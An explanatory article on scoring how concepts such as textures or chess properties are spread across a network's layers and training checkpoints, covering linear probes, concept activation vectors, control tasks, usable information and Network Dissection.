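# Measuring how concepts are distributed across layers during neural network training

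## Layers, concepts and checkpoints

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a chess position, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the numbers it receives. These lists are hard to interpret directly, but researchers can test whether they predict a property that people understand, such as "striped" or "the king is in check". Each test gives a score for one property at one layer. Repeating the test at every layer, and on copies of the network saved at different points in training, shows when the property becomes predictable and at which layers. Researchers can also use the results to study whether a network represents its input better when a property's scores are spread evenly across the layers or concentrated in a few.

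### Layers and what they pass on

A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a given input. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) reports that ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, has 100,352 activations after its last convolutional layer. To study a layer, the paper splits the network in two and writes f(x) = h(g(x)), where g covers the layers up to the split, h covers the rest, and g(x) is the list of activations at the split. The later layers can use only the information about x that g(x) contains. A score for the layer describes only g(x), so it doesn't show how the later layers use those activations.

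In the simplest design, each layer replaces its input, and networks of this kind were hard to make deeper. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The deeper network had a slightly higher error rate (28.5% against 27.9%) and did worse even on the images it had trained on. This was odd because it could in principle copy the shallower network and have its extra layers pass their input through unchanged. The paper's remedy was the residual connection, which adds the input x of a block of layers to the block's computed result F(x), so the output is y = F(x) + x. To pass its input through unchanged, the block now only has to make F(x) zero. With residual connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, while the 18-layer network's stayed at 27.9%.

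Transformers, the design behind current language models, use the same addition. In a transformer with three layers, if x is the initial encoding of the input and Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ are the layers' contributions, the final activations are x + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + Δ₃. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives this sum for any number of layers. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. The sum at layer 3 includes layer 1's contribution, so a high score at layer 3 does not prove that layer 3 contributed to it.

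In a trained network, however, a later block can add something that cancels or obscures a term added by an earlier one. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains that transformers constructed by hand for theoretical work typically avoid this, because each layer fills in components that are still zero and so overwrites nothing. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that layer 30 receives only the sum of earlier outputs, so it cannot pick out the output of layer 3 even though that output is still in the sum. The paper's design instead gives every block access to a list of earlier outputs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a current large model that widens the residual stream into several parallel streams and mixes them between blocks. For networks like these, a researcher must first decide which numbers count as "the activations of layer 12".

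### Training steps and checkpoints

A network begins with random weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what each layer computes. Each training step runs the network on a batch of examples, measures its error as a single number called the loss, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Batch sizes differ between networks, so the same step number can correspond to very different amounts of training data. In the Pythia family of language models, a step covers 2,097,152 tokens (words or pieces of words), and a full run takes 143,000 steps. AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, trained for a million steps of 4,096 positions each.

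A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights at one step. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, published 154 of them for each of 16 models: one at step 0, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. The close spacing at the start matters because a concept that appears between two checkpoints can only be dated to the gap between them. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of changes around step 1,000, rejected several other public model families because their early checkpoints were too far apart. Olmo 3 has nothing between steps 0 and 1,000 of its first training stage, and SmolLM3 has one checkpoint every 40,000 steps, or about 94 billion tokens, which is nearly a third of a whole Pythia run.

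Many developers publish only the finished network. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) cites this as the reason so few people have studied how concepts develop in CLIP, a type of model that links images with text, and its experiments used a model trained from scratch. Schmalwasser and colleagues also trained their own ResNet50 and scored it after every epoch (a full pass through the training images). Researchers studying language models have even less choice. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for large models with closely spaced public checkpoints and ended up with models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest in use.

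### Two ways to define a concept

In this literature, a concept is a property that people can name and label in data. One way to define a concept is by example. For a texture such as "striped" or "polka-dotted", Schmalwasser and colleagues take 60 images that show it and 60 random photographs, and the concept is whatever distinguishes the two sets. Nobody has to write down a rule for stripes, but if most of the striped images happen to show fabric, the concept partly includes fabric too.

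The other way is to use a function that computes a value from the input. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) includes a function that returns 1 if the player to move still has both the light-squared and dark-squared bishops, and 0 otherwise. Other functions return whole numbers, such as the difference in pawns, or continuous values, such as how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. Chess has unusually many such functions available because conventional chess programs already contain dozens of them. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses both ways for language. The twelve concepts it follows through training include parts of speech, which come from annotated text, and token frequency, which a program can count.

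Under either approach, the definition stays fixed while the network changes, so scores from different checkpoints are comparable. *Sparse CLIP* instead followed the network's own features, listing the words and images that most strongly activated each one at 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of training. Some features came to represent something entirely different as training progressed.

### The table of scores

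S(c, l, t) is the score of concept c at layer l and training step t. These scores form a three-dimensional table, and McGrath and colleagues call their pictures of it "what–when–where plots". Researchers usually fill in each cell by training a probe, a small separate model that predicts the concept from the layer's activations. They scale the score so that guessing gets zero. Wang and colleagues cover 12 concepts and 19 checkpoints, which makes 5,472 cells for the 24 layers of Pythia-410M. Each cell takes six probes because they repeat every measurement three times and run a control alongside each one.

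Here is a small invented example: one concept, "striped", in an image network with four layers.

| Training step | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Each row, excluding the input, is the concept's layer profile at one checkpoint. At step 10,000 the score climbs from 0.20 to 0.65 between layers 1 and 2 and hardly changes after that. Layer 2 apparently does most of the computation that makes stripes readable, and the 0.70 at layer 4 may come entirely from information passed on by earlier layers. Each column shows how one layer changes during training. Layer 1 scores 0.20 at step 10,000 and 0.60 at step 100,000, so stripes have become readable earlier in the network. Layer 4's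 score falls at the end, from 0.70 to 0.50. Someone who measured only the last layer would conclude that the network was losing the concept, although layers 2 and 3 score higher than at any earlier checkpoint.

The edges of the table serve as baselines, as McGrath and colleagues note of their own plots. The input column gives the score obtainable without a network, and the step 0 row gives the score from a network with random weights. Only the part of a score above both baselines is due to training. A layer cannot create new information about the input, but it can rearrange existing information into a form that a simple probe can use. McGrath and colleagues interpret scores that rise with depth this way.

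### Why researchers measure it

The first motive is to see when knowledge forms. The loss is a poor guide to this because, as Liu and colleagues point out, it falls smoothly even while a model picks up particular skills quite suddenly. They tested checkpoints on 91 small tasks, from copying a word to multi-step arithmetic, and found that different models reach a fixed accuracy threshold on these tasks in much the same order (an average rank correlation of 0.81 over 45 pairs of models). Their tests measured only the models' answers. A table of layer scores also shows where in the network knowledge forms, and it can show a change inside the network before the answers improve.

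Scores also help researchers choose a layer to inspect or edit. In Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, truthfulness is most readable around the middle of the network, while toxicity and sentiment settle in later layers, according to *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026). Looking for all three at one depth would give a weak reading of some. People who edit a model's stored knowledge must also choose a layer, and tools such as the one in *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) locate and edit knowledge in transformers. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) stress in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* that a network does not necessarily use everything it represents, so a good score is only a starting point for an edit.

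Concept scores might also help developers locate faults in training. A large run can cost millions of dollars, and Liu and colleagues note that developers monitor it mainly through the loss and a few broad benchmarks. If a model stops improving at mathematical word problems, these measures don't show whether the trouble lies in arithmetic, planning or understanding the text. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) describes a network that classifies graphs, in which the concept scores rose for about 1,500 epochs before the first layer's score collapsed, while the other layers held steady and accuracy kept rising. Whether this was a fault is debatable, since the network was getting better at its task, but accuracy alone would not have revealed the collapse. Most such findings still come after the fact. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) criticizes this and proposes a signal that needs no labels and that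 developers could watch during training.

### Three senses of "informative"

Whether an even or a concentrated profile is better depends on what "better" means. The literature uses "informative representation" in at least three senses: a probe can read concepts from the layer accurately, the layer's activations are useful for tasks the network never trained on (transfer), or the network's own outputs are good. These properties often occur together, but in some clear cases they do not.

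In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained the same image classifier with nine different training objectives. The standard objective gave the lowest accuracy on ImageNet, 77.0%, while one of the best alternatives reached 77.9%. They then froze the networks and trained a simple classifier on the activations of the second-to-last layer to recognise models of cars. On this task the standard objective gave 60.3% and the alternative only 36.7%, despite the alternative's higher ImageNet accuracy. The gap almost vanished when they retrained the whole network on each new task, so how well the objectives compare on transfer depends on whether the network is frozen or retrained.

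Within a single training run, a model's outputs can also improve while its performance after fine-tuning gets worse. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that OLMo-1B, a small open language model, kept improving between 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens of training. But after further training to follow instructions, the 3-trillion version did over 2% worse than the 2.3-trillion version on several standard benchmarks. The larger OLMo-7B showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, so the effect may depend on model size.

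*What matters for Representation Alignment* (Singh, Leng and colleagues, 2025) used 27 image networks to guide the training of a separate image generator. A linear probe's accuracy at reading object classes from a network was only weakly correlated with the quality of the generated pictures (an absolute correlation of 0.26). The similarity between neighbouring image patches, compared with distant ones, predicted quality far better, with correlations around 0.85 or higher. Because a second network made the pictures, this is indirect evidence about a network's own outputs, but it shows that an easily readable representation can be a poor guide for training another network.

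In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 new tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, from which the model produces its output. This pattern is not universal. In the video tests of *LAYERSCOPE* (2026), one model did best at its first video layer and another at its last.

Whether an even or a concentrated profile is better may therefore depend on whether the aim is to read a concept, to transfer what the network has learned, or to get good outputs. Evenness measures how equally the layers share a concept's total score, regardless of how high that total is, and in the invented table the untrained network has the most even row. A profile that is both high and even lets a researcher read the concept at almost any depth, though a single strong layer works just as well once someone has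 found it. Transfer usually draws on one layer, so weak scores elsewhere may not matter. Good outputs depend on what the last layers do with the activations they receive. In the invented table, stripes fade from layer 4 late in training, which makes them harder to read there, but the network may be classifying zebras better than before.

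## Scoring a layer by what a probe can read from it

A score in the table depends on the probe, the examples and the baseline as well as the layer, so two careful researchers can get differently shaped profiles for the same concept in the same network.

### Fitting and testing a probe

McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 recorded chess games, removed duplicates and labelled each position with the concept function, for example by whether the player to move is in check. For yes-or-no concepts like this one, they used equal numbers of yes and no positions, so a guess is right half the time. They then ran the positions through AlphaZero with its weights frozen and recorded the activations at every layer. If the network trained along with the probe, it could learn the concept from the probe's labels.

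The probe gives each activation a weight and adds up the results. If z is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant, the prediction for a concept with numerical values is the linear form

g(z) = w·z + b.

For a yes-or-no concept, the probe uses the logistic form

g(z) = σ(w·z + b), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and a result above 0.5 counts as "yes". Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimise the average of (g(z) − c)², where c is the true label, plus an L1 penalty, λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …). The penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful activations to exactly zero, so the probe uses relatively few activations, and a larger λ means it uses fewer. McGrath and colleagues chose λ by cross-validation, which compares candidate values on data not used for fitting.

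The score comes from 30,000 further positions. If a is the probe's accuracy on them and p is the accuracy of guessing, the rescaled score is (a − p)/(1 − p). With balanced data p is 0.5, so an accuracy of 85% becomes 0.70. For numerical concepts the usual score is

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g(z))² / Σ(c − c̄)²,

where c̄ is the concept's average value. A probe that always predicts the average gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. Both scales run from chance to perfection, but they measure different things, so an r² of 0.7 for mobility and a rescaled accuracy of 0.7 for check do not show that the layer represents the two concepts equally well.

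### Concept activation vectors

When a set of examples defines the concept, the same procedure produces a concept activation vector, or CAV. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of, say, striped images from those of random photographs. Its boundary is the set of points where w·z + b = 0, and w is perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side. The CAV, written v, is w scaled to length one. The classifier's accuracy on new images can serve as the layer's score. The CAV also has other uses, such as TCAV, which tests whether moving activations along v raises a class's output.

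The established way to find the boundary is with a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the widest gap between the two sets. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that computing a CAV this way took an average of 13.8 seconds in the last convolutional layer of ResNet50. That is tolerable for one concept in one network, but scoring 48 textures in four layers at 90 checkpoints, against 100 sets of random photographs each, requires about 1.7 million CAVs. Computing them one after another at that rate would take 276 days.

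FastCAV replaces the search with an average. Let μ_c be the mean activation over the concept images and μ_r the mean activation over an equal number of random images.

1. Compute the mean of all the images together, μ = (μ_c + μ_r)/2.
2. Centre the concept images by subtracting μ from the activations of each.
3. Average the centred activations, which gives μ_c − μ = (μ_c − μ_r)/2.
4. Divide by the length of this vector to get v.

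The boundary passes through μ, so b = −v·μ. In an invented layer with only two activations, let μ_c be (5, 2) and μ_r be (1, 2). Then μ is (3, 2), the averaged difference is (2, 0), v is (1, 0) and b is −3. Any image whose first activation exceeds 3 counts as striped.

This calculation ignores how much the activations vary within each set. Fisher discriminant analysis accounts for this by using the direction Σ⁻¹(μ_c − μ_r), where Σ is the within-set covariance, a table of how much each activation varies and how strongly each pair varies together. If the activations in both sets follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, and every activation varies equally and independently of the rest, Σ⁻¹ only changes the vector's length, so FastCAV and Fisher's method give the same direction.

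Real activations seldom meet these conditions, yet the full Fisher method did worse than FastCAV in ResNet50, with an average accuracy of 0.72 against 0.89. The likely reason is that 120 images are too few to estimate Σ reliably, since it has about five billion distinct entries for 100,352 activations.

FastCAV was on average 46.4 times faster than the SVM, and up to 63.6 times faster. In ResNet50's last convolutional layer it needed 0.3 seconds per CAV, which would cut the 276 days to six. This speed made it practical to score ResNet50 after every epoch. Averaged over ResNet50's layers, the two methods were about equally accurate (0.89 for FastCAV, 0.87 for the SVM). Schmalwasser and colleagues also varied the number of images. They found that accuracy stayed high with more than 60 images, and they recommend at least 60 examples per concept.

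The accuracies of FastCAV and the SVM differed by more than 25 percentage points in 2.8% of cases, and FastCAV's was more often the higher one. In one layer of ViT-B/16, an image transformer, however, the SVM reached 95% on a concept and FastCAV only 55%. Someone using FastCAV alone would have seen accuracy drop sharply at that layer and might have concluded that the concept was missing there.

FastCAV's directions are also more stable than the SVM's. The test computed each CAV 30 times, using the same concept images but new random photographs each time, and compared the resulting directions by cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). For ResNet50, the mean over all layers was 0.82 with FastCAV and 0.40 with the SVM. Part of this gap comes from the test's design, because with fixed concept images only the random photographs can shift FastCAV's average, whereas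 the SVM also runs a partly random search each time. The test does not show how much either direction would change with 60 new images of stripes.

Stability is also weak evidence that the direction is right. To check directions more directly, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) made pairs of images with and without a concept, such as a timestamp added to a photograph of skin, in *Navigating Neural Space*. The difference between a pair's activations gave the concept's true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image classifier, the difference of means was closer to the true direction than the SVM's direction was, even though the SVM separated the images better.

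Suppose activation A contains the concept plus noise, and activation B contains only the same noise. The best classifier computes A − B to cancel the noise, so it gives B a large weight even though B has nothing to do with the concept. The difference of means gives B no weight. The classifier's direction can therefore be better for reading a concept, and the difference of means better for manipulating it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* uses the plain difference of means to trace how a language model forms a concept, and a version corrected for covariance to measure accuracy.

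### Many activations, few examples

A probe's accuracy on its own training images is useless for scoring a layer this wide. With 120 images and 100,352 activations, a perfect fit has to satisfy 120 equations of the form w·z + b = label in 100,353 unknowns. Barring coincidences such as two images with identical activations, a solution exists for every possible labelling, including a random one.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained linear probes on ResNet50 for 148 kinds of object, such as cars and dogs, each with 50 images that contained the object and 50 that did not. Every probe classified all its training images correctly, but the average accuracy on new images was 81%. Many different boundaries fit the training images perfectly, so the one a probe learns depends partly on the fitting algorithm.

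By Cover's theorem, a linear probe with d adjustable weights can separate every labelling of up to d points in general position, and half of all labellings of 2d such points. With far more than 2d points, it can separate almost no random labelling. McGrath and colleagues had at least 50,363 training positions for each yes-or-no concept, so they faced much less risk of a probe fitting arbitrary labels than anyone working with 120 images.

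Testing probes on held-out data reveals the false successes, but it doesn't make scores comparable between layers of different widths. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, scored layers with both a linear classifier and one that can draw curved boundaries, using 200 examples with each concept and 200 without. The curved classifier did better, especially in the deeper layers, which they attribute to those layers being narrower. Once a layer's width fell to roughly the number of examples, linear separation often became inaccurate, although a curved boundary could still separate the examples. Extra width can also hurt, because it gives a probe more accidental features of the training images to fit. A difference in score between a wide layer and a narrow one may therefore come from the width alone.

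The problem is smaller in transformers, where residual connections keep the stream at one width, than in ResNet50, where the width changes from stage to stage. Compressing the activations before fitting the probes can partly fix it. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* compresses a model's 2,304 activations per layer to the 200 combinations that vary most, because the activations far outnumber its examples. Compressing every layer to the same number of combinations would also make the probes more comparable across layers.

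A linear probe can also score low because of how a layer arranges its clusters. Crabbé and van der Schaar imagine a network whose last layers place tigers, lions, cows and zebras in four separate clusters. If the clusters form a square with tigers and zebras at opposite corners, no straight line divides the striped animals from the plain ones, although the network distinguishes all four species perfectly.

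### Baselines and control tasks

A raw score has to be compared with a baseline. Besides the raw input and the untrained network, McGrath and colleagues used a probe trained on random labels. Such a probe should score zero, and theirs did at every layer and checkpoint.

Random labels are a good way to check an experiment for faults. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled the labels for small networks that track properties such as whether a sequence has contained an even number of ones. Accuracy on the shuffled labels stayed between 0.498 and 0.502 and did not differ between layers, while probes for the real labels reached at least 0.9997. A fault in the testing therefore could not have caused any differences between layers in the real scores.

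A random-label control cannot show how much of the answer a powerful probe computes itself. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict the final answer of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, from its activations on multiple-choice questions. A linear probe got 31.85% right. An attention probe, which learns which words of the text to draw on, got 87.98% right, but stayed at chance when trained on random labels. The paper takes this as evidence that the probe reads out the answer rather than computing it. That does not quite follow, because purely random labels have no pattern that carries over to new questions, so even a probe that computed the answers itself would fail on them.

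In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) designed random labels that carry over from training to test sentences. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model, using 45 possible tags. For the control task, they drew one tag at random for each word in the vocabulary and gave it to every occurrence of that word. If "dog" receives the adverb tag, it keeps that tag in the test sentences too. A probe can succeed at the control task by recognising each word and memorising its tag, which requires no grammar. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

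A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as the probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's extra 0.1 points of accuracy may reflect its greater power to memorise. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, the usual way of restraining such probes, did not reliably help.

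Selectivity also changed the order of the layers, as the results for the linear probe show.

| Representation | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Layer 1 has slightly higher accuracy than layer 2, which barely beats a network with random weights, but layer 2 clearly has the best selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that layer 1 preserves each word's identity more plainly, and that the probe uses that identity to predict the part of speech, since most words nearly always have the same one.

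Researchers disagree about how to interpret selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats a high value as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind that interpretation, which is that success on the control task is due to the probe alone. Its own method, which prompts the language model to do the task, scored 74.48% on a control task, so by selectivity it would count as the least trustworthy probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper indicated the opposite. The objection is reasonable, because a probe can only memorise a tag for "dog" if the layer still makes "dog" recognisable. The control score therefore depends on the layer as well as the probe, and a layer can lose selectivity just by preserving its input well.

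Later work adapts the control to the shortcut a probe seems likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning help it solve a task when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still score higher than the control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For numerical concepts, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses the ratio 1 − (probe error / control error), which is 0 when the probe and its control have equal error and 1 when the probe makes no errors.

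These arguments reflect a disagreement about how powerful a probe should be, and *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes both sides. Some researchers want the simplest probe, so that any success is due to the representation. Others want the strongest available, because a weak probe underestimates the information in a layer. The simple probe is the better choice for layer profiles, because a strong enough probe can recover almost anything from any layer that has not discarded it, which reduces the differences between layers that a profile is meant to show.

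### How a layer makes information easier to read

Linear probes often do better in deeper layers. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who introduced them for image networks, found that object classes became easier to separate with depth. The deeper layers contain no new information, because computing on data cannot increase its mutual information with anything else (the data processing inequality).

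Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, to whom an encrypted message is as informative as the plain text. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restrict the observer to a set V of allowed predictors. For each predictor, they measure the average of −log of the probability it gives to the true value, which is small when it confidently predicts correctly. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average that any predictor in V can reach for the concept Y when it sees X, and H_V(Y|∅) is the lowest it can reach without seeing X. The predictive V-information is the improvement:

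I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with a fixed spread of error, it equals the best achievable r² multiplied by the variance of Y. This second equality gives a formal basis for how McGrath and colleagues interpret rising scores. In practice, V-information is estimated from examples, and Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate's likely error shrinks as examples are added and grows with the complexity of V.

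A single unit can produce such a rise. Let the input be two random bits, x₁ and x₂, and let the concept be "the bits differ", which the input fully determines. No linear probe on the input can do better than predicting the mean, so r² is 0. Let the next layer pass on both bits and add a third activation, h, which is 1 when both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. The concept equals x₁ + x₂ − 2h, so a linear probe on this layer reads it perfectly and r² is 1.

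In a network without shortcuts, mutual information can only stay level or fall from one layer to the next, but V-information can rise, fall and rise again. If a score drops in the last layers, the network may have discarded the concept or rearranged it into a form that a linear probe cannot read.

V-information also suggests a way to deal with ELMo's word identities. The usual correction subtracts the score of a baseline, such as the word's input vector, from the layer's score. This penalises a layer for dropping information the baseline already had. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) instead compares two probes. One receives the baseline and the layer, and the other receives the baseline with zeros in place of the layer. The difference between their scores measures what the layer adds.

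ELMo's two layers held 0.20 and 0.16 bits of information about parts of speech under the usual subtraction, and 0.22 and 0.20 bits under the new method. In RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers, the usual score declined in the later layers, but the information that the input vectors lacked remained available in much deeper layers. The choice of method made no difference for names and sentiment. The researcher's choice of baseline can therefore change how evenly part-of-speech information appears to be spread across layers.

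### Accurate probes that miss the concept

A probe can pass all these checks and still respond to something other than its concept. Horses usually stand in fields, so a probe for "horse" may partly detect grass. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested how serious this problem is by deliberately training probes on images that don't contain the concept. They ran an ordinary horse probe on pictures without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as horses. They then trained a new probe to separate these false positives from other pictures without horses.

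Across 148 concepts, the misled probes reached an average accuracy of 74% on the real concepts, while the ordinary probes reached 81%. The two directions for each concept had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which appear in similar rooms. The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the misled probe was trained on images selected using the ordinary probe. Some false positives may also share legitimate features with the concept, such as the four legs common to cows and horses. Still, the 74% accuracy shows that a probe can score well without having learned the intended concept.

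Hard accuracy is the accuracy on a harder test, in which the objects were cut out and put on random backgrounds. Another measure is how much of the evidence for a concept came from the area the object covers. Chance accuracy is 0.5 throughout.

| Probe | Ordinary accuracy | Hard accuracy | Evidence on the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Difference of means | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 |
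| Trained on object outlines | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 |
| Linear classifier, pooled | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 |
| Trained on object outlines, pooled | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 |

Most of the classifier's success disappears when the original background is removed. Some of the loss may occur because pasted objects look unnatural and the network has difficulty with such pictures, but that would affect every probe in the table.

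The difference of means, which is essentially FastCAV's direction, has the lowest hard accuracy, although Pahde and colleagues found it closest to the true concept direction. The results probably differ because the concepts were different. Few other features naturally occur with a timestamp added by a researcher, so averaging removes most of what is unrelated to it, but grass appears with horses in most photographs, so averaging keeps it. A larger training set improved the classifiers but not the difference of means.

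Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose several remedies, the simplest of which is spatial pooling. A convolutional layer applies each of its detectors at every position of a grid, and an ordinary probe gives each detector a separate weight at each position. A pooled probe first adds up each detector's outputs across all positions, then uses one weight per detector. In ResNet50's final stage, pooling cuts the weights from 100,352 to 2,048, and it improved accuracy and the share of evidence on the object. Training on object outlines improves hard accuracy more, but it needs an outlined object in every training image and works poorly for concepts without a location, such as "greyscale".

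They also recommend checking what information a probe uses. A linear probe's output is a sum, so a researcher can split it by position and overlay the result on the image as a map. For "building", these maps often highlighted the upper corners of the image, where the probe may have been detecting sky. A researcher can also flip the image, remove its colour or add noise, and measure how much of the resulting change in activations lies along the CAV. These changes should barely affect the output of a good "car" probe.

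These problems also affect the choice of layer. When the paper repeated the TCAV test for "dog" in different layers, the probe's direction had no marked effect on the dog breeds in several late layers. Concepts usually become easier to read linearly with depth, so the paper suggests that the probes in those layers may have picked up the wrong features. It therefore advises against choosing a layer by accuracy alone, but does not yet measure how alignment with the intended concept changes from layer to layer.

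## Scoring single units and the output's sensitivity to a concept

A probe can combine all of a layer's activations to read a concept, and its score doesn't show whether the network's output depends on that concept. Network Dissection (2017) instead measures how well single units match a concept, and TCAV (2017) measures whether moving a layer's activations along a concept's direction raises an output. Both produce a profile across layers, which can differ considerably from a probe's profile for the same concept and network.

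### Matching units to concepts

Each unit, or detector, in a convolutional layer yields a coarse map of activations over the image. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared these maps with a collection of labelled images called Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, and most of its labels mark exact pixels. The method has five steps for each unit:

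1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge the maps to the size of the images and mark every pixel above the threshold.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept, and divide by the number that are marked, labelled or both. This ratio is the intersection over union, or IoU.
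5. Give the unit the label of the concept with the highest IoU, provided it exceeds 0.04.

The layer's score is the number of different concepts among its units' labels, which Bau and colleagues call unique detectors.

Suppose the images contain a million pixels, so that a unit marks 5,000 of them. Horses cover 10,000 pixels, of which the unit marks 1,500, so the IoU is 1,500/(5,000 + 10,000 − 1,500) = 0.11. Dogs cover 15,000 pixels, of which the unit marks 1,000, so the IoU is 1,000/19,000 = 0.05. Both values pass the threshold, but the unit counts only as a horse detector. The layer's count includes dogs only if another unit has "dog" as its best match.

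The threshold of 0.04 is low, since only 30% of this unit's marked pixels show horses. But a unit that marks 0.5% of the pixels can't reach it for any concept that covers more than 12.5% of them, because the IoU stays below 0.005/0.125 = 0.04 even when every marked pixel shows the concept. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the counts but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

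*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) is a longer account of the method. It also reports a study in which people judged written descriptions of the units in AlexNet, an early image classifier. In this study, a unit counts as interpretable if the raters accepted its description.

| AlexNet layer | Units | Interpretable | Share | Colour or texture | Object |
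|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 59% | 55 | 2 |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 49% | 98 | 22 |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 64% | 108 | 109 |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 67% | 91 | 127 |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 76% | 35 | 114 |

Object units are clearly concentrated in the later layers, but the peak layer depends on whether we count them or divide by the layer's width. Layer 4 has the most object units, while layer 5 has the highest share (45%, against 33% in layer 4) because it has fewer units overall. Dividing by width doesn't fully correct for differences in layer size. When Zhou and colleagues tripled the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet variant to 768 units, many more unique detectors appeared, although accuracy changed by only about half a percentage point. Widening the layer further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added no significant number of new concepts, so the share of units with a new concept would fall as the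 layer grew.

The automatic labels are also less reliable in early layers. Raters accepted 71% of them for layer 5 but only 37% for layer 1, compared with 91% and 82% for descriptions written by people. Bau and colleagues attribute this to Broden's limited range of colours and textures. A low count in an early layer may therefore mean that Broden lacks the right labels.

### Concepts carried by several units

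Bau and colleagues note that a concept often corresponds to a combination of units, and their method can miss such a concept completely. Suppose one unit has activation s, which is high for stripes, and another has activation r, which is high for red. If we replace them with two units whose activations are (s + r)/√2 and (r − s)/√2, neither new unit matches stripes or red well. But a linear probe can still recover s exactly by subtracting the second activation from the first and dividing by √2.

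This replacement is a rotation of the layer's activations. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which removed 80% of the unique detectors. The rotation removed no information, because the next layer could undo it and produce the same outputs. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the layers above, accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

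The result shows that the original units align with concepts far better than random directions do, so training must favour this alignment. It also shows that a layer can lose most of its detectors and remain just as useful. Something similar may happen in ordinary training. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but markedly reduced the number of detectors. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the rescaling helps the network rotate its activations.

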